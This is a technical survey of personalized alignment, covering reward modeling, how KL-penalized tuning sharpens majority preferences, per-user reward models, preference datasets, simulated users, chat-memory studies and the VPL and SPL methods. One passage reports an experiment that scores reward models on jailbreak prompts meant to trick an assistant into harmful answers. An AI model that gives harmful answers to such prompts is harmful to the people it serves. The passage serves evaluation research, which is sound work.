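# Per-user reward models and personalized alignment methods

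## Reward models and what they do with disagreement

Personalized alignment fits a language model's behavior to the preferences of a particular user or group, rather than to preferences averaged over many people. A language model generates text by predicting it a piece at a time, and before further training it continues documents rather than answering questions. Developers train it further to make it an assistant, and one stage of that training uses human judgments about which answers are better. Personalized alignment changes that stage or adds a user-specific step after it.

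The standard form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and train a scoring model on them, then optimize the language model against the scores. Developers have since added other stages around it, notably reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Preference training mostly shapes qualities that no program can check, such as tone and format, where people often want different things.

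### From choices to scores

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, developers ask for comparisons because people recognize acceptable behavior far better than they can describe it. The model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$, and training adjusts it to score preferred answers above rejected ones.

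The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring answer is preferred about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between scores.

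To train the reward model, developers minimize the sum of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all preference pairs, where $r$ is the model's score for an answer to prompt $x$, $y_w$ is the answer the person chose, and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The loss is large when the rejected answer scores higher. The reward model is usually a language model with a small addition. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for instance, it is Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct plus a layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number. Some newer reward models write a critique of the answer first and derive the score from that. The training loss has no variable for the person who made the choice.

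### Tuning the policy

The policy, written $\pi$, is the language model that produces the answers, as distinct from the model that scores them. Developers tune it to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Some papers, including that of Halpern and colleagues, use $\beta$ for the inverse of this weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from them may get high scores for bad text. Without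 the penalty, the policy would also collapse onto a few top-scoring answers.

The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Tuning multiplies the starting odds of one answer over another by $\exp(\Delta r/\beta)$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between their reward scores. Since $\beta$ is small in practice, even a small difference in score changes the odds a lot.

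Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which reaches the same target without a separate reward model. They rearrange the solution so that the score equals $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only differences between scores. This leaves a loss written in terms of the policy's probabilities, so developers can train the policy directly on preference pairs. DPO changes the computation but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and the penalty, so it handles disagreement the same way that training with a separate reward model does.

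### A majority of 60 percent

Suppose that 60% of users always prefer answer A to answer B, and 40% always prefer B. Developers fit a pooled reward model, which is a single model of everyone's preferences. A wins 60% of the comparisons in its data, so the best-fitting gap between the rewards for A and B is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. No user has a preference that weak. The model would learn the same gap if every user picked A six times out of ten.

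Suppose we tune a policy against these scores with a penalty weight of 0.1, starting from a model that gives A and B equally often. The odds of A over B become exp(0.405/0.1), which is (0.6/0.4) to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The tuned policy therefore gives A about 98% of the time, even though the majority preferring A is only 60%.

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) prove the general rule behind this arithmetic. If a share $p$ of raters prefers an answer, the optimal policy under both RLHF and DPO gives it a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}$. They put the usual penalty weight $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises population shares to between the 10th and the 100th power. At 0.1, an 80% majority receives 99.9999% of the output. These figures describe the exact optimum,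 which a training run that stops early will not reach. Still, in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) cite earlier measurements in which language models often put over 99% of their probability on the dominant opinion.

Xiao and colleagues also show that a better reward model would not fix this distortion. It comes from the tuning step, so it occurs even if the scores represent the population's preferences perfectly. They instead change the penalty so that it rewards spread in the output. Slocum and colleagues similarly split the penalty into one part for spread and another for closeness to the starting model. With the right settings, either method can make the policy answer A 60% of the time and B 40%.

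If 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, a policy that always answers A gives 60% of them the answer they prefer. Mixing the answers 60/40 without regard to who is asking lowers the expected share to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with a 51/49 split, where a policy that cannot distinguish users either fails 49% of them every time or fails all of them about half the time. Mixing does not match answers to users, but it is useful when a reader wants to see the range of opinion or when a hard problem needs several different attempts.

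How much it matters that a reward model favors the majority depends on how much of the disagreement is noise. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which described the InstructGPT models, reports that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Slocum and colleagues report 37% disagreement in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of preference pairs, and add that much of it is probably random noise. Favoring the majority helps where the disagreement is noise, because it removes errors. The case for personalization rests on the remaining differences, which recur whenever the same person chooses, but pooled data cannot show how large they are.

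### When the causes of disagreement are hidden

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies the effect of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or instructions. Its main theorem is that when there are more than two possible answers, a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks them by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average probability of winning against the others.

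Halpern and colleagues give a short explanation. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer must equal that answer's actual average win rate, since otherwise a small change in its score would improve the fit. The predicted rate rises with the score, so the answer with the higher actual win rate must have the higher score.

This can depart from majority rule. In a hypothetical example, 60% of users rank three answers A, C, B from best to worst, and 40% rank them C, B, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each of the other answers. C wins 40% against A and 100% against B, an average of 70%. The pooled model therefore scores C highest, although 60% of users prefer A to it. Without B, which nobody ranks first, A would score highest, so the learned ranking depends partly on which other answers are in the comparison set. Halpern and colleagues describe a related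 problem, in which several paraphrases of one answer can shift the scores of all the others.

In the same example, the 60% have an incentive to lie. If they falsely claim to rank B above C, C's average drops to 0.4 and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is known for this weakness, so raters who understand the procedure could gain by misreporting their preferences.

Comparisons also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users, mostly from high-income families, would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are high-income and lose 1 unit of usefulness when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 units on average, but it wins only a fifth of the comparisons, so the pooled model scores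 it lower than leaving it out. They prove that no fitting procedure can always recover the ranking by average usefulness from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They do not treat the effect as always bad. The pooled model's ranking normally matches the ranking by average usefulness if hidden causes disturb the value of every answer in the same way, and giving extreme preferences little weight offers some protection against a small group with dangerous ones.

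Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on HH-RLHF, where raters judged half of the pairs of answers by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They used jailbreak prompts, which try to trick an assistant into a harmful answer, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one. The rate was 52.4% for a model trained on the helpfulness half, 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness half, and 25.1% for one trained on both. They then trained models that give each answer a distribution of scores instead of a single score. In one version, the text of the answer accounted for 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation in score on the separate halves but only 0.53 on the combined data, which suggests that something outside the text influenced the raters' choices. Scoring answers by the pessimistic end of the distribution cut the jailbreak rate to as low as 13.4%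 but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. The hidden context in this test was the labeling instruction, so the test supports the mechanism but doesn't measure differences between people. A wide distribution also shows only that raters disagree about an answer, not which raters favor it.

The Borda theorem describes an idealized case with unlimited comparisons, in which each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes all its scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that some reward models of restricted form will misrank a pair of answers even when every rater agrees on which is better.

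### A score for each user

A per-user reward model makes the person an input. Its score, $r_u(x,y)$, is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ for user $u$, and the Bradley–Terry formula now applies to one person at a time:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, u) = \sigma\big(r_u(x,y_1) - r_u(x,y_2)\big).$$

Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, state the goal as a separate best policy for each user. With the same penalty as before, that policy maximizes

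$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_u \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The policies need not be separate models. One network that takes information about the user as an extra input also fits the definition.

In the 60/40 example, a policy that knows which answer each user prefers can serve all of them, while the best pooled policy serves 60%. Barreto and colleagues prove that choosing an answer after the user is known never does worse on average than choosing before. Their proof takes the user's preferences as known, but in practice a model has to estimate them. The same sharpening that suppressed the minority's preferred answer then applies to the estimate. If the estimated reward gap for a user favors the wrong answer by even 0.405, that user gets the wrong answer 98% of the time.

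Barreto and colleagues' method seems to need little extra data, only an anonymous rater label on each preference pair, which developers usually have and discard. But most users were never raters, so the model has to adapt to them from a handful of choices. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as a tradeoff between bias and variance. A pooled model is wrong about individuals because it averages over them, while a model fitted to one person is unreliable because it has so little data. Where users agree, Barreto and colleagues' analysis favors the pooled model, since distinguishing between users improves nothing and may require more training examples.

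Work under the name of personalization differs in what it fits. Fitting to an individual means estimating $r_u$ from that person's own choices, usually with help from other people's data. Fitting to a group means one reward function for everyone in a cluster, which Xie and colleagues recommend where single users leave too little feedback. The averaging problem then returns on a smaller scale inside each group. (Combining several groups' preferences in a single policy is a further task.)

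Developers can offer adjustable settings instead of estimating what a person wants. They build a steerable model, whose behavior the user sets at the time of use through weights, attributes or a description. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple version in which the user's stance on each quality of an answer is a number from −1 to 1. The answer's score is the sum of its ratings on those qualities, weighted by the user's stances. Settings are open to inspection, and users can correct them directly. But this approach relies on users knowing what they want and being able to say it, and Barreto and colleagues doubt that people often can.

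Guan and colleagues would have a system follow a user's preferences only within limits of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that apply to everyone. These limits restrict what the system may do for a user, but they do not determine how far the system's own aims extend.

A system's principal is the person it acts for, and tuning to $r_u$ replaces the average of many people's preferences with that one person's. Does this objective limit the system to its principal's aims, or does it give the system more to pursue on its own?

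## Data on what individual users prefer

To estimate $r_u$, developers need choices that they can trace to user $u$ through an identifier that stays the same whenever the person returns. Much of the public preference data lacks this link. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that the HH-RLHF dataset contains 169,352 comparisons by 115 raters. That average of about 1,470 comparisons per rater would be enough to study individuals, but the released data do not show who made which choice. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists Chatbot Arena and WildChat, two large collections of chatbot conversations, among the datasets that lack stable identifiers or detailed information about users.

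The number of comparisons each person makes limits how precisely a model can estimate their preferences. If every comparison tested one tendency, such as preferring the shorter of two answers, the 95% margin of error for someone who picks the shorter answer about half the time would be roughly 22 percentage points with 19 comparisons, 12 with 67, and 8 with 150. These are typical numbers of comparisons per person in three of the datasets that researchers use. The real margins are wider because people have many preferences and a given comparison may not test the one of interest.

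It also helps if several people judge the same answers, because the prompt then cannot explain their disagreement. With one judge per prompt, it is hard to tell whether a choice reflects the person's taste or the subject. Someone who asks about medication and picks cautious answers may like caution in general, or may want what anyone would want on that subject. Kirk, Liu and colleagues point out that a model trained on pooled data can pick up such patterns from the prompts alone, since people with different preferences tend to ask different things.

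### PRISM and Community Alignment

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. They drew samples of about 300 people each from the UK and the US to match census figures on age, gender and ethnicity, and ran 33 smaller national studies elsewhere. The participants were still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

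Participants first completed a survey about their background and values and wrote short instructions for how an AI model should behave. Each then held six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values, and two on something controversial. Up to four models, from a pool of 21, answered the opening prompt. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two answers at each turn. The researchers gave no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so the disagreement between participants doesn't come from differing labeling instructions, whereas some of the disagreement in HH-RLHF did.

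PRISM contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers. Zhang and colleagues count 27,172 comparisons in it, with a median of 19 per person and one judge per prompt. Comparisons after the opening turn are less informative because both answers come from the same model, are more alike and receive closer scores. The models were also told to keep answers under 50 words, which stops length from dominating the ratings but leaves little evidence of what a participant thinks about long answers.

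Zhang and colleagues began with a different problem, the lack of variety in the answers themselves. They commissioned a survey of 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among answers written to express different values. The values varied along two dimensions that political scientists use to compare countries: traditional versus secular, and concern for security versus self-expression. In every country, people's preferences varied widely on both. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers were secular and self-expressive, a range that covered only 41% of participants.

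People can't choose an answer they aren't offered, which limits what a preference dataset can show. Across the models, only 15% of sets of four answers included one that expressed traditional values. Asking a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values" raised the figure to 60%. Zhang and colleagues then tried to tune models toward each of the values, using PRISM's prompts. The fine-tuned models beat the originals about half the time, no better than chance, when trained on ordinary answer sets, and roughly 70% to 90% of the time when trained on the deliberately varied sets. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o made the training choices and judged the results, so the test shows that variety in the answers makes a value easier to learn, but it didn't measure any individual's preferences.

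Community Alignment, the dataset Zhang and colleagues then built, uses varied answers in the opening turn of every conversation. The data came from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, not from the 15,000 people in the survey. They made 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English, with a median of 67 per person. At least ten annotators judged each of 2,582 prompts. These features make the dataset better suited than PRISM to fitting models to individual users. However, the varied answers probably differ from each other more than the answers a deployed model would give one user, so a model that predicts these choices well may be worse at predicting choices between ordinary answers.

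The two datasets also store judgments differently, as these invented records show:

| Field | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Participant 412, linked to a survey profile | Annotator 1187, Brazil |
| Prompt | "Should I raise my children in my faith?" | "How do I tell my parents I'm moving abroad?" |
| Answers | Four, from different models | Three written to differ in values, plus one default answer |
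| Judgment | Scores of 82, 64, 60 and 31 | Second answer chosen |
| Explanation | A comment on the whole conversation | A sentence about this choice |

To train a Bradley–Terry model, developers convert either kind of record, scores or a single choice, into preference pairs. The four PRISM scores give six pairs, while one choice from four answers gives three. The conversion treats a pair of answers scored 82 and 31 the same as a pair scored 64 and 60, although the second difference may be noise. But it avoids comparing scores between people, which would be risky because one participant may give a 60 to express as much approval as another expresses with an 80.

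Counting pairs can overstate how much information a dataset contains. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) used data from 200 Community Alignment annotators who each had at least 50 usable pairs in English, with a median of 225 per person. Because several of those pairs come from a single judgment, they carry less information than 225 separate choices would.

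The TL;DR dataset is older and has more choices per person, but it covers a much narrower task. Stiennon and colleagues published these human comparisons of Reddit post summaries in 2020, and later researchers split them by annotator. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) train on 100 or 150 pairs from each known annotator and test on both those annotators and new ones. The annotators may disagree about how much detail a summary should keep, but their choices offer little evidence about how they would like an assistant to discuss a career change or a bereavement.

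### Simulated users

Collecting thousands of choices from each of thousands of people is expensive, so researchers often replace the people with programs. For PersonalLLM, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024), in *PersonalLLM*, gathered 10,402 prompts, each with eight answers from strong language models, and scored every answer with ten existing reward models. A simulated user is a set of weights on those ten models:

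$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_{b=1}^{10} w_{u,b}\, R_b(x,y).$$

Here $R_b$ is the score from reward model $b$, and $w_{u,b}$ is the weight that user $u$ gives it. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. Zollo and colleagues draw them at random from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ controls how evenly the weight is spread. A large $\alpha$ makes users alike, while a very small one puts almost all of each user's weight on a single reward model.

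The usual alternative is persona prompting, in which researchers describe a person to a model and ask what that person would prefer. Zollo and colleagues found that this produces too much agreement. With 500 personas, one answer won a majority on about 90% of prompts, compared with about half for their own simulated users. The overall distribution of their users' opinions also matched US survey data better than those of several older language models. The survey comparison is between populations, so it doesn't show that any simulated user resembles a real person, and Zollo and colleagues don't claim to depict human behavior accurately.

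Simulated users are easier to fit than people. Each one ranks the same answers the same way every time. In the experiments of Zollo and colleagues, each training pair also consists of a user's most and least preferred answers out of eight, which is the clearest contrast available. In addition, these users' preferences are defined as weighted sums of shared scoring functions. Several personalization methods assume exactly that form, so they have the right kind of model for simulated users, but nobody knows how well it describes people. Lee and colleagues run PersonalLLM with $\alpha$ as low as 0.001, where fitting a user is little more than finding out which of ten types they belong to.

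The artificial setup helps researchers check a method. If a per-user model predicts real choices no better than a pooled one, the method may have failed, or people's choices may contain too little stable difference to find. To separate these explanations, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial users with known likes and dislikes over ten concepts and had all of them judge answers from the same set. They made the disagreement large, so that at least two users disagree about which answer is better on 37% of the distinct pairs. If a method fails on this data, the cause is not a lack of differences between users, but success shows only that the method can find differences of this size and form.

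Kirk and colleagues compared simulated and real users in the PRISM-X experiment. Two years after PRISM, 530 of its participants returned, talked with four models without knowing which was which, and ranked them. The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographics and the descriptions they had written for PRISM. In one version GPT-4o ranked the models after reading the participant's conversations, and in the other it ranked them after holding its own.

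Across the whole group, the simulated preferences correlated almost perfectly with the human ones (0.99 and 0.98). GPT-4o picked an individual's favorite model 40% of the time when it read that person's conversations and 32% when it held its own conversations, compared with 25% by chance. Participants were not fully consistent, since the model they rated highest was also the one they ranked first in only 69% of trials. That makes 69% a fairer ceiling than 100% for the simulations, and both fall well below it.

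The close match for the group can also mislead. Of the two leading models, people slightly preferred the one fitted to each participant over the one trained on everyone's preferences together. GPT-4o ranked the two in the opposite order when it read the human conversations. A developer who relied on that simulation would have wrongly concluded that fitting to individuals did not help.

Some of the errors were systematic. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first in its input as the best in 45% of trials and the model listed last in 7%. For human participants, the figures for the four positions were between 23% and 29%. Shuffling the order of the models removes this bias from group averages, but not from individual rankings. Simulated users also leaned toward stock debates such as remote work and universal basic income, while real participants also asked about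 abortion, immigration and recent news. Kirk and colleagues note that they tested a simple, widely used way of simulating people, and that simulators trained on human behavior may do better.

### Preferences inferred from conversation

Assistants in everyday use rarely collect preference pairs from their users. They do have the users' conversations, and several companies' systems now extract lasting notes from them. ChatGPT's memory feature, for example, saves short statements about the user for later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das et al., ACM Web Conference 2026) examined the chat histories of 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the US, who had requested their data under European data-protection law and donated it. It found 2,050 memory entries in the histories of 65 of these users.

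To see whether the user or the system had initiated each entry, Dash and colleagues searched the user's preceding message for phrases such as "remember" or "add to memory". They found a request for 84 entries (4%) and none for the other 96%. A keyword search can miss unusual wording, but Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, used a search that covered four languages and allowed for misspellings, and still found no request for 95% of 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

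Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the entries by content. About 52% described the user's state of mind. Of these, 73% recorded a desire, a category that includes preferences and goals, so about 38% of all entries concern what the user wants. Intentions, emotions and beliefs each appeared in 11% to 16% of the entries about states of mind. GPT-4o also marked 28% of all entries as containing personal data in the legal sense, and 7% as containing especially sensitive kinds, most often health data. Its labels for states of mind agreed with human annotators 93% of the time, but its labels for personal data agreed only 74% of the time, so the 28% and 7% figures are rough.

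Most entries stay close to what the user wrote. GPT-4o checked them against the user's history and judged 77% to be direct statements or paraphrases and 14% to be reasonable inferences. It found weak or no support for the remaining 9%, although some of those may have come from uploaded files it was not given. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and the system stored "User likes Nirvana." That is a plausible guess, but a request is weaker evidence than a choice because the user did not turn down an alternative. The entry also doesn't show how much the user likes the band or whether they were asking for someone else.

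PRISM-X provides some evidence on how well users' behavior indicates their stated preferences. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model each participant wrote to first and which one they wrote to most. These signals matched the participant's stated favorite only about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with about 25% by chance.

Some entries are not about the user. One person asked ChatGPT to give someone, apparently a character in a piece of writing, a more interesting occupation, and the system stored the new occupation as a fact. Dash and colleagues list this among the entries with weak support. If an assistant treats such an entry as information about the user, it will tailor its answers to someone else. When the entry concerns a real friend or relative, that person has had no say in whether the system keeps it.

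Other entries start out accurate and go out of date. Zaman and Hoque describe users who asked about passing symptoms and ended up with entries such as "User experiences a persistent dry cough". General preferences seem to last longer. When PRISM-X participants reread the instructions they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that the text still described what they wanted from an AI model. A system could therefore reasonably keep a preference for blunt answers for years, but it would need to set an expiry date on entries about temporary symptoms.

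Users in both memory studies could view and delete their entries, but being able to delete an entry later is not the same as consenting to its being saved. According to Dash and colleagues, OpenAI's documentation allows ChatGPT to save useful details without being asked but says it should not do so with sensitive information such as health. The 7% of entries with especially sensitive data suggest that the system does not always follow this rule. Zaman and Hoque also found in their trials that the notice announcing a new memory did not always appear. OpenAI has since introduced a version that builds its picture of the user in the background from many conversations, so there may be no single message that a researcher or the user could check for a request to remember something.

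People seem to care how a system learns about them. PRISM-X participants rated several methods of personalization for usefulness, comfort and sense of control. Methods that rely on deliberate input, such as rating answers or stating preferences, averaged 74 out of 100, while methods that infer preferences without such input averaged 53. Participants considered learning from chat history useful but rated it lower because it left them with less control.

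## Inferring a hidden user vector from a few choices

A new user might compare a few pairs of answers, but not the thousands needed to train a reward model from scratch. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, VPL, that needs only a few choices from a new user because it also learns from other people's. VPL trains two networks together on data from many users. The first turns a handful of one person's choices into a user vector $z$, a short list of numbers that represents that person's preferences. The second uses $z$ to score answers for that person. The numbers in $z$ have no preassigned meaning, whereas in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) each number is a weight on a shared reward component.

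### The encoder and the decoder

The first network, the encoder, takes a set $D_u$ of the user's preference pairs, usually two to eight of them. A pretrained language model has already converted each prompt and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. The encoder processes each pair of embeddings, then combines the results across pairs. It outputs a normal distribution over $z$, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every number in the vector. During training, VPL draws $z$ from this distribution:

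$$z = \mu + \sigma \odot \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry.

The spread of the distribution represents the uncertainty about the user that remains after their choices. In Pets, a small artificial dataset by Poddar and colleagues, two types of user both like birds most and rabbits least, but disagree about cats and dogs. Choosing a bird over a rabbit reveals nothing about the user's type, so the distribution should stay wide. A choice between a cat and a dog should narrow it. If the two types are equally common and each such choice matches the user's type 80% of the time, one choice makes the indicated type 80% likely, and three in the same direction make it 98% likely. The encoder learns to approximate this updating without being given a list of the types.

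The second network, the decoder, is a per-user reward model. It takes the embedding of a prompt and answer together with $z$, and returns a score $r(x,y,z)$. For example, $z$ could be a single number, with the decoder giving a short answer a score of $z$ and a long one a score of $-z$. For a user with $z=1$, the short answer scores 2 points higher, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that this user picks it 88% of the time. With $z=-1$ the prediction is 12%, and with $z=0$ it is 50%.

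### The training objective

The exact probability of a user's choices is an average over every possible $z$, which is impractical to compute. VPL instead maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{u}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\big] \;-\; \kappa\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big].$$

Here $q(z \mid D_u)$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(z)$ is the prior, a distribution that is the same for everyone. (The original paper writes $\beta$ for the weight $\kappa$, which is unrelated to the penalty weight in policy training.)

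The first term is the log-probability of the choices that the user actually made. It rises when the encoder tells users apart and the decoder makes use of the difference. The second term charges for moving away from the prior. If the prior is a standard normal distribution, the charge for each number in $z$ is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \ln \sigma^2 - 1\big),$$

which is zero when $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$, the values for a user about whom nothing is known. Moving the mean to 1 costs 0.5. Training therefore favors recording something about a user only where the improvement in prediction is worth more than $\kappa$ times the cost, which discourages extreme vectors based on two or three choices.

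For a new user, the system collects labels on a few pairs and passes them through the trained encoder once, without changing any of the networks' weights. If the user makes more choices later, the system can run the encoder again. It can also use the distribution over user vectors to select the pairs that should reduce its uncertainty most. In simulated control tasks, Poddar and colleagues found that selecting pairs this way took about half as many questions as random selection to reach the same performance.

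A policy can also take $z$ as an input. During training, the developer draws vectors from the prior and rewards the policy according to $r(x,y,z)$ for each one. At deployment, the system supplies the vector it inferred for the current user, so a single policy can serve everyone.

Rewards learned for different vectors can differ greatly in scale. For example, if a user is perfectly consistent, a larger gap between scores always fits their choices better. To put the rewards on a common scale, Poddar and colleagues replace the raw reward with the average probability, between 0 and 1, that the user would prefer an outcome to others in a comparison set.

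### The original experiments

Poddar and colleagues trained such policies only in simulated control tasks, such as steering toward a user's preferred spot in a maze or putting a bowl where the user wants it. In these tasks, VPL's policies succeeded more often than policies trained on a pooled reward. For language, they trained reward models but no policies.

The main language data came from UltraFeedback, a collection of answers with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each simulated user ranked answers by one quality. With two types of user, Poddar and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the types disagreed, so a model that cannot tell the types apart should get about half right. A pooled model based on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, scored 49.8%, and VPL scored 74.7%. With four types, which agreed on some of the pairs, the pooled model scored 53.5%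 and VPL scored 61.5%.

VPL still did better than the pooled model when a quarter of the labels given to the encoder were wrong. When half were wrong, the labels carried no information, and VPL did about as well as the pooled model. These results show that an encoder can distinguish a few sharply different types of user from a few labels. However, none of the preferences came from real people, and the new users at test time belonged to types that appeared in the training data.

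The settings for the UltraFeedback experiments list $\kappa$ as zero, which removes the second term of the objective. Removing it may have made the user types easier to separate, but nothing then keeps the vectors near the prior. A policy trained on vectors drawn from the prior could therefore receive quite different vectors in use.

### When the decoder ignores the vector

Training can also produce a model in which $z$ has no effect, a failure called posterior collapse. The decoder receives the full prompt and answer, from which it can predict many choices without information about the user. Early in training, $z$ is an unreliable summary of a few noisy labels, so the decoder may learn to ignore it. Encoding information about the user then no longer improves predictions, and the divergence term pushes the encoder's output toward the prior. As a result, every user gets the same reward, as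 with a pooled model.

In *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained VPL with two Llama 3 models and counted how many numbers in the encoder's mean varied noticeably between users. On UltraFeedback data with four types of user, none did for either model at any of three values of $\kappa$.

A large weight on the divergence is one possible cause of collapse. *Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (2022) analyzes a simplified model that always collapses completely when this weight is large enough. But a large weight cannot be the whole explanation for VPL, because with two types of user, VPL collapsed at the smallest weight Kim and Kim tried and did not collapse at one ten times larger.

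A vector that varies between users may still not be useful. In one of the active runs with two types, 88% of the numbers in $z$ varied, yet VPL's accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 62.3% for a pooled model. Collapse is easy to miss because training otherwise looks normal. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) also uses "collapse" for a more obvious failure, in which VPL's encoder returned invalid numbers in two control tasks and training broke down.

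### Swap-guided Preference Learning

To compare a working encoder with a collapsed one, Kim and Kim created an opposite for each user by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in every pair. In a run where VPL worked, the swap reversed the sign of the mean $\mu$ and left the variance almost unchanged, as one would expect, because the opposite user has reversed preferences but has supplied just as much evidence. In a collapsed run, neither changed. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) describes a variant of VPL in which the symmetry is easiest to see. Its encoder can take the difference between the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers as input, and swapping the answers reverses the sign of that difference.

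Swap-guided Preference Learning (SPL) turns this observation into an additional training loss:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(\mu,\mu_{\text{swap}})\big) + \eta\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1-\cos(\ell,\ell_{\text{swap}})\big), \qquad \ell = \log \sigma^2.$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The first part is therefore zero when the means of the user and the invented opposite point in opposite directions, and the second is zero when their log-variances point in the same direction. The weight $\eta$ balances the two parts. The decoder never has to predict the opposite user's choices, which would often be plainly worse answers.

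SPL also reshapes the encoder's normal distribution, because a few choices may fit two very different interpretations of a user, which a distribution with a single peak represents badly. To do this, SPL shifts and rescales $z$ twice. It splits an extra encoder output into a part that changes sign under the exchange, which controls the shift, and a part that stays the same, which controls the scale.

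The last component changes how $z$ enters the decoder. VPL attaches $z$ to the answer's embedding $e$. SPL uses $z$ to compute a multiplier and an offset for each number in that embedding:

$$e' = \gamma(z) \odot e + \delta(z).$$

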